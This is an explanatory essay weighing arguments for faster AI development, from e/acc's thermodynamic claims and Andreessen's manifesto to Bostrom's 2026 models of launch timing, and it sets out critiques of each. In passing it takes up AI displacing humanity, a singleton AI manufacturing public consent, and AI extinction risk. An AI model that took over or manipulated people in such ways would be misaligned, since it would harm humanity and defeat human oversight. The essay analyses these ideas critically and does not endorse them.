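People who publicly call for faster AI rarely cite longtermist writing. Barnett is the clearest exception. The two best-known manifestos for speed never mention Bostrom's 2003 argument, though they share some of its imagery. When the heads of AI companies debated the pace of development in autumn 2026, their reported remarks were about safety, cost and competition.

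People can use longtermist ideas to argue for faster AI in several ways. Barnett cites longtermist texts and argues with their premises, and Bostrom's 2026 paper on people now alive builds on his earlier work. Others borrow the picture of a civilisation spreading among the stars without the reasoning behind it. Some reverse a term's usual use, calling stagnation or delay the catastrophe. Many people point to what we lose by waiting, an argument that takes no view about the distant future. A single text often does more than one of these.

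*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a 2022 essay by the physicist Guillaume Verdon and a pseudonymous co-author, Bayeslord, borrows the imagery of existential risk most fully. It set out effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement for the fastest possible technological growth. Verdon restated his views in 2026 in an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu for a documentary called *Machine God*. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen (2023), makes the best-known argument that delaying AI causes harm. *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, in The Times of Israel, reports President Trump's response in autumn 2026 to calls for a slowdown.

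| Date | Who | Words | What the argument rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Verdon and Bayeslord | Follow the "will of the universe" | Physics favours civilisations that capture more energy |
| October 2023 | Andreessen | Deaths that AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" | Lives lost while people wait |
| February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance | "Hand-wringing about safety" will not win the AI future | American industry and jobs |
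| 2026 | Barnett | "Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating" | Bostrom's argument, with a premise disputed |
| 2026 | Verdon, to Hsu | "Accelerate or die" | Groups that fail to adapt disappear |
| September 2026 | President Trump | "Very negative forces" are behind the concerns | The danger is exaggerated |

### The physics of effective accelerationism

Verdon worked at Google X and posted online as Based Beff Jezos, a play on Jeff Bezos, until *Forbes* identified him. He told Hsu that he wrote the essay in his last two weeks of holiday before founding Extropic, which designs low-energy AI hardware. The movement's name, e/acc, is a response to effective altruism. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes one of his slogans, that e/acc is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

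The essay starts from the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter with a steady outside supply of energy tends to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing energy and giving it off again. He called this dissipative adaptation. A plant, for example, takes in sunlight, grows and gives off heat. Verdon and Bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turns it into entropy (disorder).

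They extend this principle from molecules to economies. They count evolution as a special case because it favours whatever replicates best. Intelligence, they argue, lets an organism find resources more quickly than evolution could. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and call capitalism a form of intelligence because it sends resources to the useful ones. Most free energy lies outside the solar system, so they think civilisation should go there to get it. The aim of e/acc is to speed up this whole process.

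The word "exponentially" comes from a result in statistical physics, the Jarzynski–Crooks theorem. In a simple form, it compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^ΔS,

where ΔS is the total entropy produced, measured in natural units. A process that produces 10 units of entropy is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. This explains why eggs break and never reassemble. It does not compare two different futures, such as a frugal civilisation and one that uses all the energy it can find.

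England did extend the idea to different outcomes, but their likelihood then also depends on how quickly matter can reach each one and how easily it can leave. A burning forest gives off energy far faster than a living one, yet fires burn out and forests grow back. Even if the tendency holds for civilisations, it doesn't determine how soon they will capture more energy. A civilisation that built superintelligence in 2060 could capture as much energy in the long run as one that built it in 2027, apart from small losses from the delay.

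Verdon and Bayeslord use another theorem to argue against regulation. The statistician Ronald Fisher showed that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness within it. From this, Verdon and Bayeslord infer that an economy adapts faster when many firms try different things. They add that regulators have crude models and incomplete information, and that a centralised system fails everywhere if someone corrupts its centre.

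These are reasonable arguments for decentralisation in most industries. But natural selection improves a population by removing its less fit members, which only works if some members survive. If one experiment could kill everyone, having thousands of other people try something different doesn't help.

Hsu suggested to Verdon that people worried about AI would accept as much variety as possible, provided that the chance of disaster for humans stayed very low. Verdon replied that nobody can make that trade, because disruptive inventions come from the same rare, extreme events that regulators would suppress. I don't think this is right, since a government can restrict one kind of experiment and leave the others alone. For example, only two laboratories in the world officially hold live smallpox virus, and biotechnology still has plenty of variety.

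### Leaving biology behind

The essay states "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". It says the "light of consciousness/intelligence" will have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars. Elon Musk has used the phrase "light of consciousness" to argue for settling other planets, so the phrase is not evidence that the essay's authors had read philosophy.

Verdon and Bayeslord care whether the machines are conscious, but they say there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligence, which would think without experiencing anything, because it would be at an evolutionary disadvantage to the conscious kind. They offer no evidence for this. If they are wrong, the result could be a rich machine civilisation with nobody conscious inside it, which is one of Bostrom's examples of an existential catastrophe.

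The essay's picture of untapped energy beyond the solar system resembles Bostrom's image of suns shining on empty rooms, but Verdon and Bayeslord do not cite his argument, and they value different things. Bostrom thinks unused starlight matters because people could have lived good lives with it, whereas Verdon and Bayeslord treat capturing energy and increasing intelligence as the goals. By their measure, ten billion contented people who used little power would do badly, and a vast industrial system could do very well even if nobody enjoyed it.

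Changing what counts as valuable doesn't by itself make speed more important than safety. If total energy captured is all that matters, the earlier break-even calculation gives the same result as it did for well-being.

If AI displaced humanity and went on to capture the energy of the galaxy, e/acc could count that as a success rather than a loss. Someone who accepts this view has much less reason to fear an AI takeover, but neither the Jarzynski–Crooks theorem nor the size of the galaxy establishes that replacing humanity would be a success.

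### Is what nature favours good?

In the eighteenth century, David Hume pointed out that facts about what happens do not by themselves show what ought to happen. One reader raised this objection below the essay with the example of a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should nourish younger living things. The doctor explains the nitrogen cycle to her instead. His explanation could be entirely correct without giving anyone a reason to let her die.

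The e/acc conclusion follows only if the growth that physics favours is also good. Someone could defend that premise by pointing to the health and wealth that growth has brought. But this defence values growth for the sake of health and wealth, so we would have to ask whether faster AI puts them at risk.

It is also unclear why the movement is necessary. Verdon told Hsu that progress is inevitable and that people can't stop it. Yet he thinks e/acc helped to prevent over-regulation in the United States, and he fears a world government that would stifle progress. If such a government is possible, physics doesn't guarantee the result he wants. His best answer is that people can still avoid "unnecessary suffering on the way there". That aim is sensible, but elsewhere in the interview he dismisses suffering as not objective from the standpoint of physics.

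Hsu never put Hume's objection to Verdon directly. Verdon comes closest to answering it in his account of pleasure and pain. He says pain is the body's estimate that it may be about to die. Because this estimate is "noisy", he would rather measure persistence directly, by how long a living system lasts and how much energy it uses to maintain itself.

This may well explain why pain evolved, but it doesn't follow that pain matters only as a warning. Almost everyone thinks a patient with an hour to live should have morphine, even though it does nothing for anyone's survival.

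Verdon also compares critics who say that e/acc cares too little about humans to people yelling at Galileo for moving the Earth from the centre of the universe. But astronomers could use a telescope to check Galileo's claim about where the planets are, whereas it is hard to imagine an observation that would show a civilisation to be twice as good because it uses twice as much power.

Verdon is more persuasive when he criticises the view that only pleasure matters. He argues that maximising pleasure leads to drugs, slot machines and endless short videos, and many philosophers share that worry. But Bostrom's ranking of safety above speed never depended on pleasure alone. Verdon also wants a morality that could include machines, but that doesn't require measuring energy, since Bostrom's estimates already count minds that run on computers.

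It's hard to know how literally to take the slogans. Verdon says he deliberately made Beff Jezos an extreme character because social media rewarded strong opinions and he wanted to counterbalance the caution he saw around him. By 2026 his own position had softened slightly. He told interviewers that some balance between central control and decentralisation is important and that AI might eventually need some regulation, though he thinks none is best for now.

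### Treating a delay as if it were for ever

In the 2026 interview, Verdon says we can't even estimate the "opportunity cost" of "killing AI in the womb". "Opportunity cost" is a common term in economics, and he doesn't connect it with the subtitle of Bostrom's paper. More importantly, he compares having AI with never having it, which would lose all its benefits, whereas a ten-year pause would lose ten years of them.

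His asteroid example has the same problem. He imagines one Earth that keeps accelerating and builds defences, and another that sinks into a technological dark age. As the Sun moves through the plane of the galaxy, more asteroids arrive, and one destroys the second Earth. Bostrom would call the dark age itself an existential catastrophe, well before the asteroid struck.

A pause in AI development would be much less severe than a dark age. Ord estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million per century, so ten more years without better defences would add a risk of about one in ten million. If the pause lowered the risk from AI by even a thousandth of a percentage point, that reduction would be a hundred times larger than the added risk.

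Hsu, who is sympathetic to Verdon, describes even higher stakes. He introduces Verdon as someone who wants to "explore the light cone", the part of the universe that a traveller could reach without exceeding the speed of light. Later Hsu suggests that AI running on quantum computers might perceive many branches of reality at once, so that a whole multiverse is at stake. He thinks people who worry about human extinction don't see how much there is to gain.

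Hsu's argument here is the closest the interview comes to an astronomical-stakes argument for speed. Like the argument about trillions of lives per second, it fails because a larger prize increases the loss from delay and the loss from extinction equally.

"Accelerate or die" is an argument about competition. Verdon says that people who embrace technology will pass on their genes and ideas, while those who retreat from it will fade away. This gives each group a reason to keep up with its rivals, but it doesn't give everyone a reason to go faster, because no group would fall behind if they all slowed down together.

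Hsu accepts that coordination would remove the pressure, but he thinks it would require a world government. Verdon fears that such a government would control a "singleton AI" able to manufacture public consent for anything it did. "Singleton" is Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, and Verdon uses it for the disaster he thinks safety advocates could cause. Peter Thiel and Leopold Aschenbrenner also raise dictatorship in the debate over speed. The commentator James Pethokoukis argues that faster progress could make humanity safer.

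Verdon goes further and blames the fear of AI for the danger itself. He calls this "hyperstition", meaning that a belief helps to bring about what it describes. If researchers train a model to carry out cyberattacks so that they can study the threat, they may end up with a model that is good at cyberattacks. This is a real drawback of some safety research. But Verdon also tells worried people that AI doom becomes less likely if they stop thinking about it, which is a much stronger claim. Thinking about a danger can also help reduce it, as when engineers make bridges safer by studying how they collapse.

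Another interviewer asked Verdon whether he would want China to pause if the United States did. He said that even if the two countries made a deal, there would be secret cheating, because there is "too much upside" in AI. If he is right, a treaty would need very good inspection. His objection doesn't depend on thermodynamics, and it is worth taking seriously whatever one believes about the long-term future.

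### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. He published his manifesto in October 2023, about seven months after the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed the manifesto in a podcast episode, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, which the firm posted on its podcast and posted again in January 2026.

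Andreessen's argument from preventable deaths cites car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. It doesn't rely on any premise about future generations, because the victims are people who die while a useful technology is delayed. Bostrom raises a similar concern in his 2026 paper, but he weighs the people AI might save against the chance that AI kills everyone, while Andreessen counts only the people saved.

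"Murder" is also a strange word for this. If a regulator requires another year of tests on a promising drug, some patients may die who would have lived had they received it sooner. The regulator didn't murder them, because the tests could have shown that the drug was deadly. And if deaths caused by delay count as murder, deaths caused by haste seem to be just as bad.

The examples also cover much more than the technology that most pause proposals target. A system that helps cars avoid collisions doesn't have to be superintelligent, and the pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have let carmakers keep improving their software. Andreessen objects to "any deceleration of AI", so he never has to say which benefits a particular pause would delay.

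Andreessen also borrows some cosmic imagery. He writes that our descendants will live in the stars and that the "ultimate mission of technology" is to advance life there as well as on Earth. He thinks the population could quite easily reach 50 billion or more, then grow far beyond that as people settle other planets.

Andreessen values a larger population at least partly for what it would invent, although his argument may sound like the total view. He follows the economist Julian Simon, who called people "the ultimate resource" because they produce ideas and progress. Andreessen also doesn't try to calculate how much would be lost by delaying the settlement of space. His figure of 50 billion people is about six times the present population, while Bostrom's estimate for biological humans in the Virgo Supercluster is two trillion times larger than Andreessen's figure.

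The manifesto lists "existential risk" first among twelve names for what Andreessen calls a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life. The list also includes "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Andreessen doesn't discuss what "existential risk" means or who introduced the term.

A little further on, Andreessen writes that "our enemy is stagnation". Permanent stagnation is one kind of existential catastrophe, so the term he attacks covers one of his own greatest fears. He disagrees about which danger is more likely. He thinks growth keeps societies alive and trying to restrain it leads to collapse.

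He ends with a list of 56 "patron saints" for readers who want to learn more, which does not include Bostrom or Ord. Based Beff Jezos and Bayeslord come first, and the others include economists, physicists, the accelerationist philosopher Nick Land and John Galt, a character in a novel.

Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, a critical newsletter essay, dismisses both effective altruism and e/acc as a thin layer of philosophy over the technology industry's usual pursuit of money. Andreessen, Verdon and Barnett all stand to gain from rapid growth in AI. Barnett co-founded Mechanize, which builds environments for training the leading models. Their financial interest is a good reason to check their premises, but it doesn't show which premises are false, and Barnett's argument in particular is careful enough to need an answer.

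### Officials and company heads in 2025 and 2026

Vance made his remark in a speech at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said the AI future would be won by building, and he spoke about power plants, chip factories, workers and American leadership. Someone could agree with him without having a view on whether humanity should settle other galaxies.

By the summer of 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government for tools to slow AI if that became necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

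The argument became much more public in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that both rivals supported the call.

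People who want to expand into space don't always want faster AI. Verdon told Hsu that Musk's pitch for SpaceX was "straight up e/acc gospel" because it included a swarm of satellites around the Sun, yet Musk agreed with Amodei about slowing down. Wanting to reach the stars is consistent with wanting to be careful on the way, and Bostrom recommended both in his 2003 paper.

ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops inside the leading AI companies. He also proposed that democratic governments coordinate with one another and try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, though he admitted that cooperation with China would be difficult. OpenAI said it would support international arrangements for deciding when development should slow or stop.

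Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures have significant costs. He thought pacing would be "well worth this cost". Bostrom also weighed the harm of delay against the safety it could bring, but Altman's remark is not a longtermist argument. He gave no figure for future lives and didn't need one, since most people alive today also want to avoid dying in an AI accident.

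Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed a coordinated slowdown. ABC News reports that some technology leaders bristled at the idea that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. Trump complained that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers.

These objections are about how large the risk is and who can control it. They could be correct even if Bostrom's premises stay the same. If companies could already make AI as safe as a pause would, even someone who cared only about the next billion years would have no reason to wait.

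## Does concern for people alive today favour speed?

People alive today have a reason to want advanced AI soon, because they will die without it and it might save them. Bostrom made this point in 2003, in the same paper where he ranked safety above speed, and in 2026 he developed it into mathematical models. In these models, under many assumptions, people now alive would do best if superintelligence arrived within a few years, even at a considerable risk of killing everyone. The models count only how long and how well those people live, and leave out what they want to happen after their deaths.

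### The exception in the 2003 paper

In the last section of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considers what someone should do if only existing people count. He first supposes that nobody now alive has a realistic chance of seeing humanity settle space. Extinction would then mean a loss of about 40 years per person, which he puts in the same range as the losses from world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be one important cause among several.

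Bostrom then argues that nobody can be sure enough of that. Technological forecasts have a poor record, and he thinks it would be unwarranted to give less than a 1% chance to breakthroughs that would keep some people now living alive until space is open to them. How much they would gain is less obvious. Money does less for people once their basic needs are met, and Bostrom remarks that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off in well-being than many people of modest means. But new technology might convert resources into things that keep adding to well-being, such as greater mental powers or billions of years of subjective life. In that case, even a 1% chance of living to see it could be astronomically valuable to people alive today.

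People alive today could miss out on the benefits of future technology if humanity goes extinct or if they die of old age first. Bostrom concludes that the person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh these dangers against each other, and that doing so should lead her to "emphasize speed of technological development".

The person-affecting perspective favours speed, because people now alive may die within the next century and advanced technology may save them. Bostrom raised this point in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which introduced considerations for and against accelerating superintelligence, and repeated it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. From the impersonal perspective, however, faster progress in computer hardware looks bad, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post that summarises part of the book's fourteenth chapter.

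The post adds, however, that once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life, people who hold the person-affecting view should start to fear existential risk again, because they now have a very long life to lose. The prospect of a longer life makes them both impatient and careful, and it takes a calculation to find out which effect is larger.

### Why a 97% risk could raise life expectancy

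Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that a player can put the gun down and be safe, but humanity has no such option. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

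He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery the patient may live for several more months, but faces a small risk of death each day, which adds up. Surgery carries a much larger immediate risk of death, but success would bring many healthy years. The patient might also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

The simplest model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If the launch goes well, he assumes, new medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

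(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97%.

The highest risk worth taking depends on how much the medicine achieves. Bostrom calculates that it would be 33% if the medicine added only 20 years of life, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

The model also assumes that every successful launch brings these gains to everyone. If a launch that doesn't kill us has only a 10% chance of producing the long lives, and otherwise changes nothing, the threshold falls to 77%. With a 1% chance it is still 25%, so someone who followed the model would accept a one-in-four risk of killing everyone for a one-in-a-hundred chance of living 1,400 years. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised a similar worry in the comments when Bostrom posted the paper there. He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a very small chance of immortality.

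Bostrom told another reader that it could be "highly misleading" to say the model shows that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy would rise at that level of risk, and he built the later models to include some of what it leaves out.

### How long is it worth waiting?

The second model lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. It uses four quantities:

- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, set at 1/40, or 2.5%.
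- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, set at 1/1,400.
- *p*₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate at which that probability falls. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

If the launch comes after *t* years, a person's expected remaining life is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁.

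The first term counts the years people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well, and then by 1,400 years. Bostrom finds the launch time that makes the total as large as possible:

*t** = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the calculated wait is zero or less, the best time to launch is now. If risk falls by 10% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately when the initial risk is 5%, wait about 0.7 years when it is 20%, and wait about 9.4 years when it is 50%.

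If the risk is 20%, delaying a year for safety work removes about two percentage points of it, which is worth 28 years to someone who stands to gain 1,400. But that person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during the year and losing a prospect worth 1,120 years, an expected loss of 28 years. The gain and loss nearly cancel out, so the best wait is short. If the risk is 5%, the year's delay gains about 7 years and loses about 33, while at 50% it gains 70 and loses less than 20.

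Whenever the formula favours waiting, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), which is 18.6% in this example. The wait is longer if the risk starts at 50% than if it starts at 20%, but in both cases the launch carries an 18.6% chance that everyone dies. Because the risk falls during the wait while this threshold stays the same, running the model again one year into a three-year wait gives a remaining wait of two years. One reader had feared that it would give three years every time.

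Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an earlier launch. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, 1.7 years is enough. If it removes only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that the best time is now. In Bostrom's results the long waits appear when the initial risk is very high and progress is fairly slow. (One of them contains a misprint, which a reader found by recalculating: at 95% initial risk and 1% progress a year, the wait should be 31.4 years instead of 14.3.)

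The model's result depends little on the figure of 1,400 years, which another reader called arbitrary. The reader claimed that a million years would have made the model recommend an immediate launch in all but extreme cases, but even if a successful launch abolished death entirely (*m*₁ = 0), the risk at launch would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. As with the trillions of future lives, a larger benefit increases the losses from delay and from failure by the same factor.

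The death rate matters far more. A constant 2.5% a year gives an average of 40 remaining years, but most real deaths come in old age. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The share will rise as the people now alive grow older, but it will probably stay well below 2.5% for the next decade or so. At 1%, the same formula gives a wait of 8.6 years instead of eight months if the initial risk is 20%, and about 17 years if it is 50%. So even someone who cares only about the lifespans of living people may have reason to wait much longer than the published figures suggest.

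### Discounting, risk aversion and better lives

Bostrom next changes his assumptions about what people want from their extra years. The table shows how long they should wait if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each column keeps the assumptions of the previous column and adds one.

| Risk if launched today | Basic model | With a 3% discount rate | And life after launch is twice as good | And people are averse to risk |
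|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting future years of life favours waiting, because most of the benefits of a launch are centuries away, while death in a failed launch is immediate. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years of life today, and the 40 years expected without AI are worth about 18. If people had to choose between launching now and never launching, the highest risk of death worth accepting would fall from 97% to 44%. Discounting has the opposite effect if life after the launch would be much better, because people who discount the future want that improvement sooner.

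Risk aversion also favours a longer wait. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin for double their remaining life or immediate death, so he adjusts his model to count each extra year of life for less than the last. His main setting assumes only mild risk aversion. Someone with that attitude who didn't discount the future would still accept the coin toss if winning multiplied their remaining life by more than about 2.6. Many people would presumably refuse, and for them the wait should be longer than the table shows.

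The economist Charles Jones had already studied a similar trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which Bostrom summarises. In Jones's model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has the same small chance each year of causing extinction. A risk of 1% a year, for example, adds up to about 33% over 40 years. Jones finds that how long to run the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If AI also lowers death rates, the total risk worth taking is much greater.

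Longer lives can justify more risk than greater wealth can, because a second healthy lifetime could be worth as much as the first, while a person who already has a comfortable house gains little from another. Suppose AI made people with 40 years left so rich that each year was a quarter better. They should then accept a risk of death of up to 20%. If AI also doubled their remaining years, they should accept up to 60%.

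The same reasoning can also favour caution. Bostrom cites earlier work in which Jones argues that people spend more on staying alive as they grow richer, so it can be best to restrain growth or direct invention towards safety. So whether Jones's economics supports faster AI depends on whether AI would lengthen people's lives or only make them richer.

### The old, the sick and the poor

People differ widely from the average. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the formula implies that someone in their eighties with a 10% chance of dying each year should accept an immediate launch at any risk below about 48%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to give everyone. In terms of survival, that person gains nothing from a launch this year instead of next, and should let the risk keep falling until their own death rate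 starts to rise with age.

Bostrom recognises this conflict. The old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and can't wait as long. Many moral views give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and he argues that the best launch date is earlier on those views. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that people there can still expect somewhat fewer remaining years of life on average.

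If a life of about 70 years were already complete, so that later years added little, the old would have little to gain from an early launch, and it could deprive the young of an ordinary lifespan. Bostrom accepts that the best launch date would then be significantly later, but he rejects the premise. He thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, and that future medicine might remove these. Many old people value their time highly even in present conditions. When researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of their last year they would trade for excellent health, over two-thirds would part with no more than a month.

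People also care about their families. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, though her grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

### Hurrying first and pausing later

In the models so far, people could launch superintelligence today and safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions by dividing the wait into two phases. The first lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human abilities or better, is ready to deploy. The second is any deliberate pause after that.

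He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, because researchers could then examine the actual system and use its abilities in their work. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next twelve months, then more slowly. The best pause is about nine months if today's risk is 20% and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

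Bostrom then lets people shorten the first phase too. In the same scenario, if today's risk is 50% or lower, they do best to skip the five years and build AGI at once, then pause for at most 1.3 years. Starting from 50%, that pause would reduce the risk to about 26%. If today's risk is 80%, they should use the full five years and then pause for another 2.2 years.

This is the basis for Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to hurry assumes a burst of progress after AGI arrives, which is plausible, but nobody can measure the assumed rates beforehand. The advice also depends on someone being able to pause at the right moment. Bostrom puts the leading company's advantage at a few months, so a company that paused alone for 1.3 years would probably lose its lead. If people hurried and then found they couldn't pause, they would have given up years of safety work for nothing.

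A further version adds safety tests, which a dangerous system usually fails and a fairly safe one usually passes. The best time to launch then depends on the results, sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

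### Do people want only to live longer?

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", because its models treat the launch date as if someone could choose it. In reality, nobody controls the date, and a pause could backfire. He also postponed the impersonal analysis, which he says on LessWrong "might never get done", and left out what he calls arcane matters, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds.

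In the LessWrong discussion, Jan Kulveit, who works on AI safety, objected that the paper is too narrow even as an account of people alive today. He argued that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand, and that a count of healthy years leaves these wishes out. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He had discussed love for children and parents, and he thought AI could help people understand the world. He said the wish that the world not end belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had set aside.

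That last reply doesn't answer the objection, because people alive today can themselves want humanity to continue. A person-affecting view may count only people's experiences, but it may also count what they want to happen after they die. If it does, their wish for humanity to continue belongs in this calculation, whatever a separate study of future generations might find.

Including all future generations could change the result greatly. One reader rebuilt the basic model and supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for their sake. At 20% initial risk, with 10% of the remaining risk removed each year, the wait before launch grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and by the model's formula the chance of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. If people would give up half of their life expectancy, every wait in the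 basic model grew to at least 28 years.

Habryka argued that people do care about future generations, citing rules for nuclear waste that cover hundreds of years. He also thought that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if the people now alive lived happily. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones, and often leave debts to later generations. Another reader cited falling birth rates and a survey in which respondents did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked a plain question about it.

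This evidence suggests that most people put their families well ahead of distant generations, but not that they place no value on humanity's survival. In the 10% calculation, placing even a fairly small value on survival is enough to lengthen the delay from months to a decade.

Another reader asked people to imagine killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. In the first model, this is equivalent to a 97% chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the trade monstrous, even though, unlike extinction, it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that there may be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. His reply explains why the trade is worse than life expectancy alone would indicate, but not why the end of humanity should count for nothing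 beyond the individual deaths.

### Consent to the operation

A patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, whereas developing superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including 20-year-olds who would rather wait. Häggström criticises the 2026 paper for omitting the question of consent, which he calls "shockingly elitist". He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first, but he doesn't ask for unanimity because that would amount to a ban.

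Häggström also doubts that people want to trade a risk of early death for a chance at a much longer life. He expects that the average person would react with disbelief if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. A defender of the models might say that people misjudge their own interests. Häggström calls that paternalism, and he rejects it when it means accepting a high chance that everyone dies.

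Bostrom came closest to answering this when Kulveit complained that the paper gives the decision to a utilitarian planner. He said that an analyst can work out how a choice would affect various interests without settling who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds before the patient decides. He added that the real decision will probably come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate.

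This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't show that anyone may act on the result without asking the people affected. In the models, a launch date that suits the old can be much too early for the young, which gives people more reason to insist on being asked.

### Other ways to live longer

The case for hurrying is strongest if only superintelligence can save people now alive. Bostrom calculates that if death rates fell to the post-launch level before launch, as soon as AGI was ready, the best pause in the five-year scenario would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 at 50% initial risk. Expecting medical progress could also justify waiting. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they might sensibly postpone the launch for 50 years, since their risk of dying during that time would be lower than in ten years at today's death rates.

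One reader objected that Bostrom treats this as a special case and never estimates how likely it is. Others asked why he had left out cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom answered that progress in cryonics or in the medicine of ageing would be a good way to make a later launch the best option for people now alive. He thought there was a decent chance that existing preservation methods work, but hardly anyone uses them. Research on ageing has been slow, though he thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

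His answer suggests a policy that both sides could support, which is to fund research on the diseases of old age. Such research saves lives directly and also reduces the number of people who would die while AI is delayed. An advocate of speed whose main concern is the 170,000 deaths a day should want this research at least as much as a faster route to superintelligence.

Readers also asked who would receive the new medicine. If only a few thousand billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would hardly change, and almost nobody would have a reason to take the risk. Others pointed out that the basic models contain no outcome worse than death. A small group that controlled superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, in which case a longer life would be no benefit. Both possibilities lower the risk worth accepting, though nobody knows by how much.

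### How others have quoted the paper

Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper carelessly, using the surgery comparison as a general case for acceleration and retreating to the narrow calculation when challenged. Bostrom called this "plausible" and said that staying on message was not his strength. Häggström is more suspicious of Bostrom's intent, and describes the sentence that postpones the impersonal analysis as "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown any reckless policy readers draw from the numbers.

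The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted Bostrom's abstract without commentary. Its readers therefore saw that he takes a person-affecting stance and that a badly run pause could do harm, but not that he supports no particular policy, which the abstract omits. The abstract also opens with the surgery comparison, stated without qualification, and only later mentions whose interests count.

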